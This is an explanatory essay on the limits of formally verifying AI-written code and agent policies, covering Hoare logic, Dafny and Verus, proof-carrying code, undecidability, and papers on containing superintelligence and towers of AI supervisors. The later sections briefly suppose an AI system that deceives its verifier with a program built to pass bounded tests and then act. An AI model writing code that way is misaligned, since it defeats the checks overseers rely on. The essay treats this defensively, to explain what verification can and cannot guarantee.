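# Can automated verifiers soundly certify the safety of AI-generated code and agent policies?

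## What a verifier claims when it certifies a program or a policy

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a stated requirement. A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects the claim that another program meets its requirement. A certificate is either the verifier's acceptance or the finite, machine-checkable evidence behind it. Formal verification goes back to the 1960s, but it remained a specialist practice because experts needed years to verify a substantial application by hand.

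AI systems now write much of the code that might need verifying. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, cites reports from Google and Microsoft that AI writes 25 to 30 per cent of their new code. AI systems also write proofs. Metz (New York Times, 2026) describes startups such as Axiom and laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI that hope to use AI to verify software in hours or days. The certificates their users would receive mean something narrower than the word "certificate" suggests.

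### A specification and a proof in two lines

A specification is the formal statement of what a program must do. It usually consists of a precondition, which must be true when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. Here is a function that takes money out of an account, in the syntax of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) returns (result: int)
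  requires 0 <= amount <= balance
  ensures  result >= 0
{
  result := balance - amount;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced a notation for such claims, P {Q} R, now called a Hoare triple. It means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes.

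Two of Hoare's rules suffice for `withdraw`. The axiom of assignment covers statements of the form x := f. Whatever is to be true of x afterwards must already be true of f beforehand, so one takes the postcondition and writes f in place of x. The rule of consequence allows anyone to replace a precondition with another that implies it. The proof is then:

1. balance − amount ≥ 0 { result := balance − amount } result ≥ 0, by the axiom of assignment.
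2. 0 ≤ amount ≤ balance { result := balance − amount } result ≥ 0, by the rule of consequence, since amount ≤ balance implies balance − amount ≥ 0.

These two lines cover every pair of integers that meets the precondition, but they don't use the condition 0 ≤ amount. A programmer could delete that condition and the verifier would still accept the function, even though a customer could then "withdraw" −50 and increase their balance.

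In larger programs, functions depend on each other's specifications. The guide to Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, illustrates this with `octuple`, a function that multiplies an 8-bit integer by eight through repeated addition. Such an integer holds only values from −128 to 127, so Verus rejects the function until the programmer adds a precondition that keeps the input between −16 and 15. When Verus checks another function that calls `octuple` with 20, it reports an error. But Verus erases specifications before compilation and adds no run-time checks, so an unverified caller can still pass 20.

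Hoare specified that a triple describes a program's results only if the program terminates. A version of `withdraw` that loops forever therefore satisfies the triple above, because it never returns a negative number. For this reason, computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that something never happens, for instance that a balance never falls below zero, and a finite run is enough to expose a violation. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for instance that every valid request gets an answer. No finite run can refute it, because the answer may still come. Dafny programmers can prove termination separately, with a `decreases` clause that names a quantity that must shrink at each recursive call. Without some such addition, a useless program can still be certified safe, and so can an agent that refuses every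 request, since it breaks no rule of the form "never do this".

### Solvers, kernels and tests

Dafny and Verus leave most of the proving to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a logical formula true. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) describes how Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language, Boogie, whose tool generates formulas called verification conditions for a solver such as Z3 to check. For `withdraw`, the condition is that, for all integers, 0 ≤ amount ≤ balance implies balance − amount ≥ 0. The solver looks for a pair of numbers that makes the left side true and the right side false. If it establishes that no such pair exists, the verifier accepts the program, and the programmer may never see a proof.

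Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle instead use a small component, called the proof kernel, to check each step of an explicit proof. A person or a program can construct that proof with any amount of automation. De Moura, who created Lean, puts the size of a suitable kernel at a few thousand lines of code. Other people can reimplement a kernel that small in another language and compare the results. The people and tools that helped find the proof, including any AI system, can make mistakes without endangering the result, because the kernel would reject a bad step.

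De Moura, who has an obvious stake in the comparison, also objects that solver-based proofs often break when the solver updates or when a programmer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. This is a real drawback, but it is separate from the question of trust, because a broken proof leaves a true claim uncertified rather than certifying a false one. The stronger reason to prefer a kernel is that it is small, while a user of Dafny or Verus has to rely on large programs both to translate the code into formulas and to solve them.

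Most programmers still rely on testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. If `withdraw` took two 64-bit integers, there would be 2^128 possible input pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A test suite would sample a handful of them, while the proof covers them all. But a test runs the compiled program on a real machine, and the two-line proof covers neither. Tests can also expose a mistake in the specification. HAMR's *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support Formal Verification*, the documentation of a toolkit that generates Verus specifications, recommends concrete test cases for this purpose, even after the proof of a component is complete.

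### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A verifier is sound if, whenever it accepts that program Q meets specification S, Q does meet S. It is complete if it accepts every such claim that is true. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Undecidability theorems rule out an automated verifier that always gives an answer and is both sound and complete for all programs, so designers who care about safety give up completeness.

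A verifier can reject correct code. In an example from the Verus guide, Verus rejects the true assertion that `octuple(10)` equals 80 before the programmer adds a postcondition to `octuple`. Verus checks each function separately, using only the specifications of the functions it calls, so without a postcondition it cannot derive the result. Rejection therefore means that the verifier found no proof, which is weak evidence that the code is wrong.

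Soundness depends on how the tool is implemented, and tools have bugs. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a certificate to mean what it should. Hoare listed the main parts when he wrote that great reliance on a program's results would require proofs of the program, its compiler and the hardware. Dafny's trusted base includes the translator to Boogie, the solver and the compiler. Nezamabadi and colleagues point out that nobody has proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct and that earlier researchers found soundness bugs in both.

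Their remedy is to verify the verifier. They defined the meaning of a subset of Dafny with loops, arrays and recursive method calls in the proof assistant HOL4. They then proved correct a verification condition generator and a compiler for that subset, and used the compiler to translate 18 example programs to machine code. In related work, VerusBelt (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) gives the first semantic soundness proof for a significant subset of Verus. Neither project removes the trusted base. The verified Dafny compiler still takes its input from an extended version of Dafny's existing front end, and someone still has to judge whether the formal definition of the language is right. For example, the Dafny reference leaves the initial contents of an array arbitrary, while the HOL4 definition fills it with default values. A proof that relied on those defaults would not carry over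 to another Dafny compiler.

Programmers can enlarge the trusted base themselves. Most verifiers have escape hatches, language features that make them accept a statement without proof. In Verus, the line `assume(false)` allows a proof that 2 + 2 = 5. Escape hatches have legitimate uses, such as marking the boundary between verified code and an unverified library, but Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* states that the code's correctness then depends on those assumptions as well as on the verification.

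### Two things called an agent policy

The word "policy" has two unrelated meanings in work on AI agents, and a certificate covers something different in each case.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a trained network that maps observed states to actions, such as a drone's steering commands. The verifier needs both the network π and a model f of how the environment responds, which together determine the next state, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, π(s_t)). A typical safety claim is that from every starting state in a set S₀, the state never enters a set U of unsafe states. This resembles a Hoare triple for a program that never ends, with S₀ as the precondition. The claim depends on f, which only approximates the physical world.

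For agents built on language models, a policy is usually a set of written rules. The agent proposes actions, such as a payment or a database query, and a tool-call gate allows or refuses each one according to those rules. A gate for a banking agent might allow a transfer only if 0 ≤ amount ≤ balance. The verifier examines the rules and the code that enforces them. The certificate doesn't depend on what the language model proposes, so the verifier doesn't need a specification of the model, which no one has. The certificate covers only the actions that pass through the gate, and it doesn't establish whether the agent was right to propose the transfer.

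Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach to each action it selects a proof that the action complies with a formal rule. His method turns the rule into arithmetic in which zero stands for true and any positive number for false. An equation t = t′ becomes (t − t′)², a range check becomes 0 if satisfied and 1 if not, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the rule is that result = balance − amount and that amount lies between 0 and balance. With a balance of 100, an amount of 30 and a result of 70, the sum is 0 + 0, so the action complies. With an amount of 130 and a result of −30, the equation still holds but the range check fails, so the sum is 1 and the action does not comply. A cryptographic proof system can then certify that the sum is zero without the recipient redoing the computation and, if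 necessary, without revealing the figures. Gabbay outlines the method and leaves questions of deployment open. Each of his certificates covers a single action, whereas the proof of `withdraw` covers all possible inputs.

### Proofs from a producer nobody trusts

Gabbay's idea descends from proof-carrying code, which Necula set out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Necula considered a computer that receives a program from a stranger. A cryptographic signature would identify the stranger, but even trusted people make errors, so Necula asked the stranger to supply a proof with the program.

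The recipient, whom Necula calls the code consumer, publishes a safety policy that states which operations a program may perform, under what conditions, and what must hold when it exchanges data with the host. The code producer compiles the program and proves that it obeys the policy. The consumer then computes the verification condition from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves it. If it does, the consumer runs the code with no further checks. A producer cannot get code accepted by attaching a valid proof of an easier theorem, because the consumer computes which theorem is needed. An altered program or proof usually fails the check, and if it passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

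The consumer has to trust the policy and the proof checker. Necula reduced proof checking to type checking in a simple logical language, and a naive implementation of the rules takes a couple of pages of code. Finding the proof can be slow and may need human help, but the producer does this, and only once.

This approach appeals when the producer is an AI system because the consumer does not need to know how the model works, how often it errs, or whether someone poisoned its training data. Necula doubted that his method of generating proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and had more hope for compilers that would produce proofs as they compiled. De Moura argues that AI is removing this obstacle. His main evidence is an experiment in which Claude, a general-purpose model, converted the compression library zlib to Lean with minimal human guidance and proved that decompression recovers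 the original data. He concedes that zlib is simpler than a database engine or a distributed system.

The protection depends on who writes the policy. One of Necula's examples is a routine that sums a list of integers, with a policy that covers memory access and data types. A routine that returned 0 for every list would also satisfy that policy. This is acceptable in Necula's scheme because the consumer chose the policy and knows what it leaves out. If an AI system writes the code, the specification and the proof, a successful check shows that the code meets the specification, but the consumer still has to find out what the specification requires.

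### The certificate written out as a conditional

With these pieces in place, the content of a certificate fits in one sentence:

> If the trusted base is correct, the model matches the real system, and the precondition holds whenever the code runs, then the property holds.

A valid proof establishes the whole if-then sentence, but not the part after "then" on its own. If a condition fails, the property may or may not hold. For example, the zlib theorem applies only to data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, a limit that de Moura describes as an artefact of how the AI constructed the proof. The theorem does not establish whether the program handles larger files correctly.

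Each condition can fail for `withdraw`. A bug in the solver could lead Dafny to accept a faulty version of the function. The precondition fails if an unverified web form passes an amount larger than the balance. The model can fail because the proof assumes that nobody else changes the balance. Suppose two requests for 80 arrive together and both read a balance of 100. Each call returns 20, as certified, but the bank has paid out 160 from an account that held 100. An unsound abstraction is a model that leaves out behaviour the real system can show, and a hidden assumption is a condition that the proof depends on but the stated property does not include.

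A certificate can also be valid but worthless. If the precondition were amount < 0 and amount > balance and balance ≥ 0, no input could meet it, so the verifier would accept any function body and the certificate would be vacuous.

Finally, even when all the conditions hold, the property can be the wrong one. The postcondition of `withdraw` requires only a non-negative result, so a version that always returns 0, and so empties the account at every withdrawal, also passes. A faithful specification, one that captures what the people who asked for the software meant, would also require result = balance − amount. The verifier cannot add this requirement, because its only information about what the bank wanted is the specification. Gabbay gives the same caution about his cryptographic certificates, which show that an action satisfies the formal rule. People must still judge whether the rule is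 the right one.

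## What the undecidability theorems rule out and what they leave possible

The undecidability theorems, proved between the 1930s and the 1950s, rule out a sound and complete verifier that always gives an answer. Several recent papers draw conclusions about AI systems from these theorems. Some of the conclusions follow, but others depend on assumptions that a designer does not have to accept. The theorems apply to verifiers that must answer correctly for every program, whereas a user usually wants a certificate for one particular program.

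### From the halting problem to safety

The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Turing and Church showed independently in the 1930s that no algorithm solves it for all programs and inputs. Suppose a program D did. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of a program n and uses D to check whether n stops when given its own text. G loops forever if D outputs "stops", and stops if D outputs "runs forever". When G runs on its own text, D's output is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

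Anyone can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no procedure can confirm every case in which a program runs forever. If one existed, running it alongside the program would eventually show whether the program halts, which would solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that never halts on any input lacks the property, and some program q has it. (If the program that never halts has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) For any machine M and input w, we can write a program that first runs M on w and then behaves like q. This program has the property exactly when M halts on w, so an algorithm that decided the property would solve the halting problem. The theorem covers only behaviour, and an algorithm can easily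 decide whether a program's text is shorter than 100 lines.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this kind of construction to safety. Given a machine T and an input I, their program HaltHarm simulates T on I and then executes a routine that harms people. The simulated T has no access to the outside world, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. An algorithm that could decide, for every program, whether it does harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

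Programs of this form need not look contrived. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example in which the forbidden act is opening a safe:

```
n := 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n := n + 2
open_safe()
```

Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so a certificate of its safety would amount to a proof of the conjecture. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so any feasible test will pass the program. Pérez-Acle ran it with limits of up to a million steps, enough to check every even number from 4 to 2,000,004. As a control, he wrote a similar program for the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and the test caught the violation at step 1,001.

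Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can contain a superintelligence depends on assumptions beyond the undecidability theorem. They define containment as a control strategy that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that also stopped some harmless actions would fail this definition, although it might be acceptable in practice. They also assume that the machine can simulate any other machine and that its language includes an operation that harms people. Designers could grant the first ability without the second. An interpreter, for example, can run arbitrary computations without having any instruction that harms people. They dismiss restricted programs because, they argue, a superintelligence would need a general-purpose language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. Those features concern what the machine can compute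 and observe, but the theorem applies only if its actions are equally unrestricted.

### What finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle considers a verifier that takes a program and a proposed certificate, always finishes its check, and accepts or rejects. The search for a certificate may go on forever. A proof kernel is such a verifier, since it can check any finished proof but cannot guarantee that anyone will find one. He calls a class of programs confirmable if some verifier of this kind accepts at least one certificate for each program in the class and none for any program outside it.

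The class of unsafe programs is confirmable. The certificate is the number of steps the program takes to open the safe, and the verifier checks it by running the program for that many steps. The construction above shows that the class of safe programs is not confirmable.

He adds two further requirements. Confidentiality means that a program which receives a secret bit publishes the same sequence of values whether the bit is 0 or 1. Response means that the program eventually answers every request. For each requirement he builds programs from an arbitrary machine M so that compliance depends on whether M halts:

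| Requirement | Program built from M | If M never halts | If M halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Run M, then open the safe | Complies | Violates |
| Confidentiality | Run M, then publish the secret bit | Complies | Violates |
| Confidentiality | If the bit is 0, publish 0 at once; if it is 1, run M and then publish 0 | Violates | Complies |
| Response | On request number n, run M for n steps; loop forever if M halts within them, otherwise answer | Complies | Violates |
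| Response | On any request, run M and then answer | Violates | Complies |

In every row, a certificate for the verdict in the third column would prove that M never halts, and no verifier has such a certificate for every M that never halts. For safety, this limits only the confirmation of compliance. For confidentiality and response, it also limits the confirmation of violations, so there are leaks and unanswered requests that no amount of watching would confirm. The confidentiality result depends on what the observer can see. Pérez-Acle's observer ignores timing and cannot distinguish a program that has stopped from one that is still running without producing output.

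He then shows that a rule about visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when two conditions hold. A finite record of events, on finitely many inputs, must be enough to settle that the program complies, whatever it does afterwards, and an algorithm must be able to list all such records. This parallels the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a classical result about the functions that programs compute, and extends it to visible actions such as publishing a value.

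Every rule either permits or forbids a program that never does anything visible. If the rule permits it, a verifier cannot confirm compliance in every case, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act. Safety rules are of this kind. If the rule forbids it, a verifier cannot confirm every violation, for the same reason.

Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules that one run can confirm that a program calls an audit function on input 0, but no finite record can confirm that it does so on every input, because the record covers only finitely many inputs. In practice, most safety requirements apply to every input, and rewording them to be confirmable would often leave out the part people care about.

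### A safe program that every sound verifier omits

The argument so far shows that a sound verifier must miss some safe programs without identifying one. Pérez-Acle constructs one for any given verifier V. A classical result, Kleene's recursion theorem, allows a program to refer to its own code. The program q uses this as follows:

1. It lists all possible certificates in order.
2. It runs V on each one, to see whether V accepts it as a certificate that q is safe.
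3. If V ever accepts, q opens the safe.

If V accepted any certificate for q, q would find that certificate and open the safe, so V would have certified an unsafe program. A sound V therefore accepts no certificate for q. The search then runs forever and the safe stays closed, so q is a safe program that V never certifies.

The program q is longer than V by only a constant amount. Pérez-Acle built it for four simple sound verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and the additional code was 938 to 949 characters long. None of the verifiers certified its own version of q, and none of these programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

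Anyone who knows that V is sound can conclude from the argument above that q is safe. They could extend V to accept q as a special case, but the extended verifier would fail to accept another safe program, and so would every further extension of this kind.

V's refusal to certify q is a small practical loss, because q does no useful work. The refusal also prevents a hostile producer from gaining anything from q.

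### What a time limit changes

If a program may run for at most T steps, a verifier can decide whether it opens the safe by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a verifier which always answers correctly cannot be much faster than this in the worst case.

Suppose a verifier D decides, for every program and every T, whether the program stays safe for T steps. Let d be a program that runs D on d's own code with the limit T. If D's verdict is "safe", d takes an unsafe action, and if it is "unsafe", d does nothing. If D answers early enough for d to act within the limit, the verdict is wrong. A verifier that is always right must therefore run for almost T steps on d, up to a factor for the overhead of simulation. The length of d grows only with the logarithm of T, so a short program can require a long check.

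Pérez-Acle tested eight verifiers against such programs, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the program for the entire limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the steps, one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin.

Real computers are finite, so the question is decidable for them in principle. A program with m bits of state, counting both its memory and its position in the code, has at most 2^m different states. If it has not opened the safe after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will never open it. But by the same argument, an always-correct verifier needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of these programs. With 100 bits, that is about 1.3 × 10^30 steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

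These results don't conflict with the two-line proof about `withdraw`, which covers infinitely many inputs. The lower bound applies to verifiers that must give a correct answer for every program. Dafny is allowed to fail to find a proof, so it can be fast on programs where a proof is easy.

### Accepting enough programs without accepting a bad one

A verifier that may decline programs still has to admit enough of them to be useful. Pérez-Acle makes this precise by separating the programs that a verifier must admit from those that it may admit. Let P be the set of all programs that comply with a rule, and let O be the subset of P that the verifier must admit. The set A of programs that the verifier admits must contain all of O and nothing outside P. It doesn't matter which other programs in P it admits.

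He proves that a verifier that always answers can do this exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the verifier may never answer for some programs, A need only be confirmable. When O contains every safe program, neither kind of set exists. But if O contains only programs that load a number and return it, the verifier can recognise them from their text.

Even a sound verifier can reject many safe programs if A is chosen crudely. Pérez-Acle examined every possible program of a simple kind with three, four or five states, including more than five million at the largest size. For safety, he admitted only programs whose text did not contain the forbidden operation. This rule never admitted an unsafe program, but the share of safe programs it admitted fell from 71.9 per cent with three states to 47.3 per cent with five. Under the corresponding rule for confidentiality, which admitted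 only programs that publish nothing, the share fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. These losses come from the crudeness of the rules, since an exact algorithm exists for such small finite systems.

### Hasan's complexity threshold

Alfonseca and colleagues' paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2021. Pérez-Acle's is an unreviewed preprint, although its main proofs adapt textbook arguments and are short enough to check by hand. Two other unreviewed preprints from 2026 have broader conclusions but weaker arguments.

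Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification fails beyond a certain level of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

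Hasan encodes a single interaction with an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy. He writes P(x) for the claim that the output satisfies the policy, and K(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints x. He proves that for any sound formal theory, once n is large enough, the theory proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". His proof uses a program that searches all proofs in the theory for a statement of this form and prints the x in it. The program consists of fixed code and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. If the program found such an x, K(x) would be at most a constant plus about log n, which contradicts K(x) > n when n is large.

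The proof is correct, but it is essentially Chaitin's theorem of 1974, that a formal theory cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain threshold. The claim about the policy plays no part in the contradiction. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions of high complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier has to prove only P(x), not anything about K(x). Suppose a banking agent must keep each transfer between zero and the customer's balance, and the input includes a message of a million random characters. The interaction has enormous complexity, but two numerical comparisons establish that the agent complied.

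Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance, as in proof-carrying code. But he has already defined a verifier as a program that checks a given proof against a statement, so his theorem covers this approach too. If his conclusion were true, some compliant outputs would have no proof in the theory to attach. Proof-carrying code changes who has to find the proof, but it cannot make an unprovable statement provable in the same logic. A consumer who adopts a stronger logic still has a fixed proof checker of the kind the theorem covers.

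### Self-modifying systems and towers of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a certificate still holds after a system changes its own code. He represents self-modification as an update rule, meaning any algorithm that takes a program and produces its successor. He proves that if an update rule can break the safety property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status under the update.

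He infers that even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be. One of his own examples contradicts this. In that example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update keeps only the program's answer to input 0. No successor answers every input, so when a program is known to be safe, an algorithm can always correctly predict that its successor won't be. The general question is undecidable in this example only because it also covers programs not known to be safe or unsafe before the update.

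A certificate can remain valid even if the system keeps changing its behaviour. Suppose that a system must answer every request and must never answer 13, and that each update adds one to all its answers. If the system starts by answering 14 to every request, it will answer 15 after the first update, 16 after the second, and so on. Induction proves that it never breaks the rule, although every update changes its behaviour. The same update would make a system that always answers 12 break the rule.

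Gumbau Mezquita then considers a tower of supervisors, in which a second AI system checks the first, a third checks the second, and so on. He argues that the uncertainty recurs at every level and that the top supervisor is never certified. The theorem assumes that every supervisor can perform arbitrary computation and rewrites itself under an update rule that can break the property. He defends this assumption by claiming that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, so a violation can go undetected in the rest.

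That is true of tests. He proves that if a verdict depends only on what a system does on finitely many inputs, some system will behave well on those inputs and badly on others. But a verifier that reads the code isn't limited this way. A proof kernel can check a proof about a program far more complicated than itself, and nobody has to let the kernel modify itself. The tower of verifiers can end with the kernel, as long as the people involved trust it and the rest of the trusted base.

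He also argues that finite hardware does not avoid the problem of undecidability. Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) shows that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. However, he accepts that an exhaustive search can determine whether a sentence holds in any one fixed finite structure, and a deployed agent runs on particular hardware. The more serious obstacle is the computation such a search requires, which grows exponentially with memory.

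All of these arguments depend on the system being free to become anything. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his theorem on self-modification may not apply if designers limit the update rule to a fixed set of permitted changes, which he rightly counts as a sacrifice of generality. Similarly, he notes that a system required to supply a proof with every action would have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long. These are reasons to expect slower or less capable systems, but they don't show that certification is impossible. The objections here concern the June 2026 version of his preprint, which he has since revised and retitled.

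### Ways round the theorems

Undecidability applies to questions about infinitely many programs. Any single program is either safe or not, and people can look for a proof. They may fail to find one, as everyone so far has with the Goldbach program. The verifier's logic may also contain no such proof. If V accepts exactly the proofs of one formal theory, then q is safe but that theory cannot prove it. Neither difficulty arises for `withdraw`.

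Another approach is to restrict the programming language, but Pérez-Acle shows that requiring every program to terminate isn't enough to avoid undecidability. His counterexample is a program that, on input n, returns 1 if a machine M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. It terminates on every input, but deciding whether it always returns 0 requires deciding whether M ever halts. An effective restriction must also limit the inputs or the form of the program. One of his examples is the verifier in the Linux kernel, which examines small extension programs before they run and rejects any it cannot prove safe, including some safe ones.

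Time limits also work, with the drawback described above, but they change the requirement. Ethereum, a system for running programs on a shared public ledger, charges for each step of computation, so every transaction has a limit on its number of steps. A certificate that a program is safe up to one limit does not show that a later run with a higher limit is safe.

Another option is to prevent a forbidden action instead of predicting it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares three ways to enforce a security policy. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and the policies it can enforce exactly are the decidable ones. An execution monitor watches the program as it runs and intervenes when the next step would violate the policy. A program rewriter changes the program beforehand so that it cannot violate the policy.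 The paper's example is a policy that forbids programs to write to a disk's boot sector. Deciding in advance which programs comply is impossible in general, but a monitor can check the address before each write.

For prohibitions of this kind, rewriting programs avoids most of the limits imposed by the undecidability theorems. A rewriter can replace every instruction that opens the safe with an instruction to stop. A safe program never reaches those instructions, so its behaviour stays the same. The new program is trivial to certify because its text no longer contains the forbidden operation. This works for the Goldbach program even though nobody knows whether the original is safe. A verifier that accepts only rewritten programs therefore rejects many safe programs, but it accepts a version of each that behaves the same way. When an operation is forbidden only in some circumstances, a rewriter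 can insert a check before it, as tool-call gates do for the actions of language-model agents.

Hamlen and colleagues distinguish enforcement that fails because the mechanism cannot compute the answer from enforcement that fails because it cannot observe the relevant events. A monitor avoids the first problem only when it can observe those events, and many harms are not single operations that a computer can recognise. A monitor also works by blocking forbidden steps, and a program that fails to respond never takes one. A wrapper could return a default answer after a deadline, but users would then not get what they asked for.

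A program's author can write a proof along with the program. The undecidability theorems concern verifiers that receive arbitrary programs, whereas an AI system that has to deliver certified code can choose which program to write. If it cannot prove one version safe, it can add a run-time check, bound a loop or use a simpler algorithm. This approach still excludes infinitely many safe programs, but the user needs only one that does the job and comes with a proof. The theorems do not determine whether such a program exists.

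### How often the hard cases arise

A theorem about all programs does not show how many of them are hard to check. Pérez-Acle tried to measure this with 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2 per cent of those with 24. With 16 steps it missed 2.9 per cent of the longest unsafe programs, and with 32 steps 0.2 per cent. A test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

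For confidentiality, by contrast, the test wrongly rejected up to 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on their length, no matter how long it ran. Pérez-Acle examined those still rejected after 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that each publishes the same endless sequence for both values of the secret bit, but at different speeds. At any cut-off, the output for one value is longer than for the other, so the test wrongly treats them as different.

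He also ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a smaller version of the same language. Every unsafe program committed its first violation by step 6. Methods that abstain unless they have conclusive evidence made no errors and settled 98.2 per cent of the safety cases and 42.6 per cent of the confidentiality cases with a known answer.

These are randomly drawn programs of at most two dozen instructions in an artificial language. They don't resemble code written by programmers or language models, and Pérez-Acle warns that another distribution would give different rates. The experiment supports the narrower point that hard cases are rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard.

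An AI system with a reason to deceive its verifier would choose its program deliberately, and a simple program can defeat a test. One of Pérez-Acle's designed programs counts down from a number d and then performs the forbidden act at step 2d + 3. With d = 500,000, it passes any test of a million steps. A verifier that reasons about the code could establish that the countdown ends and that the forbidden act comes next. The Goldbach program would be far harder to analyze, but a sound verifier would withhold a certificate. Hostile programs can increase the number of rejections from such a verifier, but they cannot obtain a false certificate. Experiments on code that people want are needed to measure how many useful programs it would also reject.

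## False premises, hidden assumptions and unsound abstractions

An if-then sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false. A certificate has this form, so it can mislead people even when its proof contains no mistake.

### Proving anything from a contradiction

Anyone who accepts both a statement and its negation can prove whatever they like. Suppose the premises about a bank account include both "balance ≥ 20" and "balance < 20". Here is a proof that `withdraw` returns a million:

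1. balance ≥ 20, by the first premise.
2. Either balance ≥ 20 or result = 1,000,000, because an "or" statement is true when one half of it is.
3. balance < 20, by the second premise, so the first half of the "or" statement is false.
4. The other half must then be true, so result = 1,000,000.

A proof kernel would accept the proof because every step is valid, but the same steps would prove both that the result is 7 and that it isn't.

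Conditions that make sense separately can produce such a contradiction together. In the following version of `withdraw`, the first condition sets a minimum withdrawal of 20, and a programmer has copied the second from a function for nearly empty accounts:

```
method withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) returns (result: int)
  requires 20 <= amount <= balance
  requires balance < 20
  ensures  result == 1000000
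{
  result := balance - amount;
}
```

The axiom of assignment says that the postcondition holds if balance − amount = 1,000,000 before the assignment. The rule of consequence then requires the precondition to imply that equation. It does, because the precondition requires 20 ≤ balance < 20, which is never true, and a false statement implies every statement. The solver therefore finds no counterexample, and Dafny accepts the function, as it would with any other postcondition.

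A verified caller would expose this mistake, because Dafny makes each one prove the precondition of `withdraw`, and a contradictory precondition can't be proved. If only unverified code calls the function, the contradiction goes undetected.

Inconsistent axioms do more damage than a contradictory precondition, which makes only one function's certificate meaningless. The verifier accepts an axiom without proof and can use it wherever it is in scope. Suppose someone describes a bank's fee function with two axioms: fee(a) ≥ 1 and fee(a) ≤ a for every integer a. Setting a = 0 gives 1 ≤ fee(0) ≤ 0, which is impossible. This contradiction allows a proof of any claim in every function that can use the axioms. Verifying the callers doesn't help, because their proofs can use the axioms too.

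### A theorem with impossible hypotheses

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) describe using AI agents to translate a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry concerns the zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function of complex numbers, in the quadrant where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. It lists these zeros in order of increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed a list of all of them in order of increasing real part.

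No such list exists, because the function has a symmetry that produces zeros in this quadrant with real parts arbitrarily close to 0. Whichever zero comes first in the list, another has a smaller real part. The hypotheses of the Lean theorem therefore contradict each other, and its conclusion about the position of the zeros follows trivially. Lean accepted the proof, and every language-model judge in the experiment approved the translation.

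Mei and Douglas caught the error with a mechanical check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a placeholder about which nothing is known, then reruns the same proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the most likely explanation is that the hypotheses contradict each other.

This success is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers had already found the contradiction by reading the proof, which prompted Mei and Douglas to build the check. On a separate collection of 617 statements from research projects, their vacuity checks flagged 12, and experts judged 4 to be real defects and 8 to be false alarms. The check can also miss contradictions, because it examines only one proof. If the hypotheses conflict but the proof doesn't use the conflict, replacing the conclusion will break the proof, and the theorem will pass the check.

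### Vacuity detection in model checking

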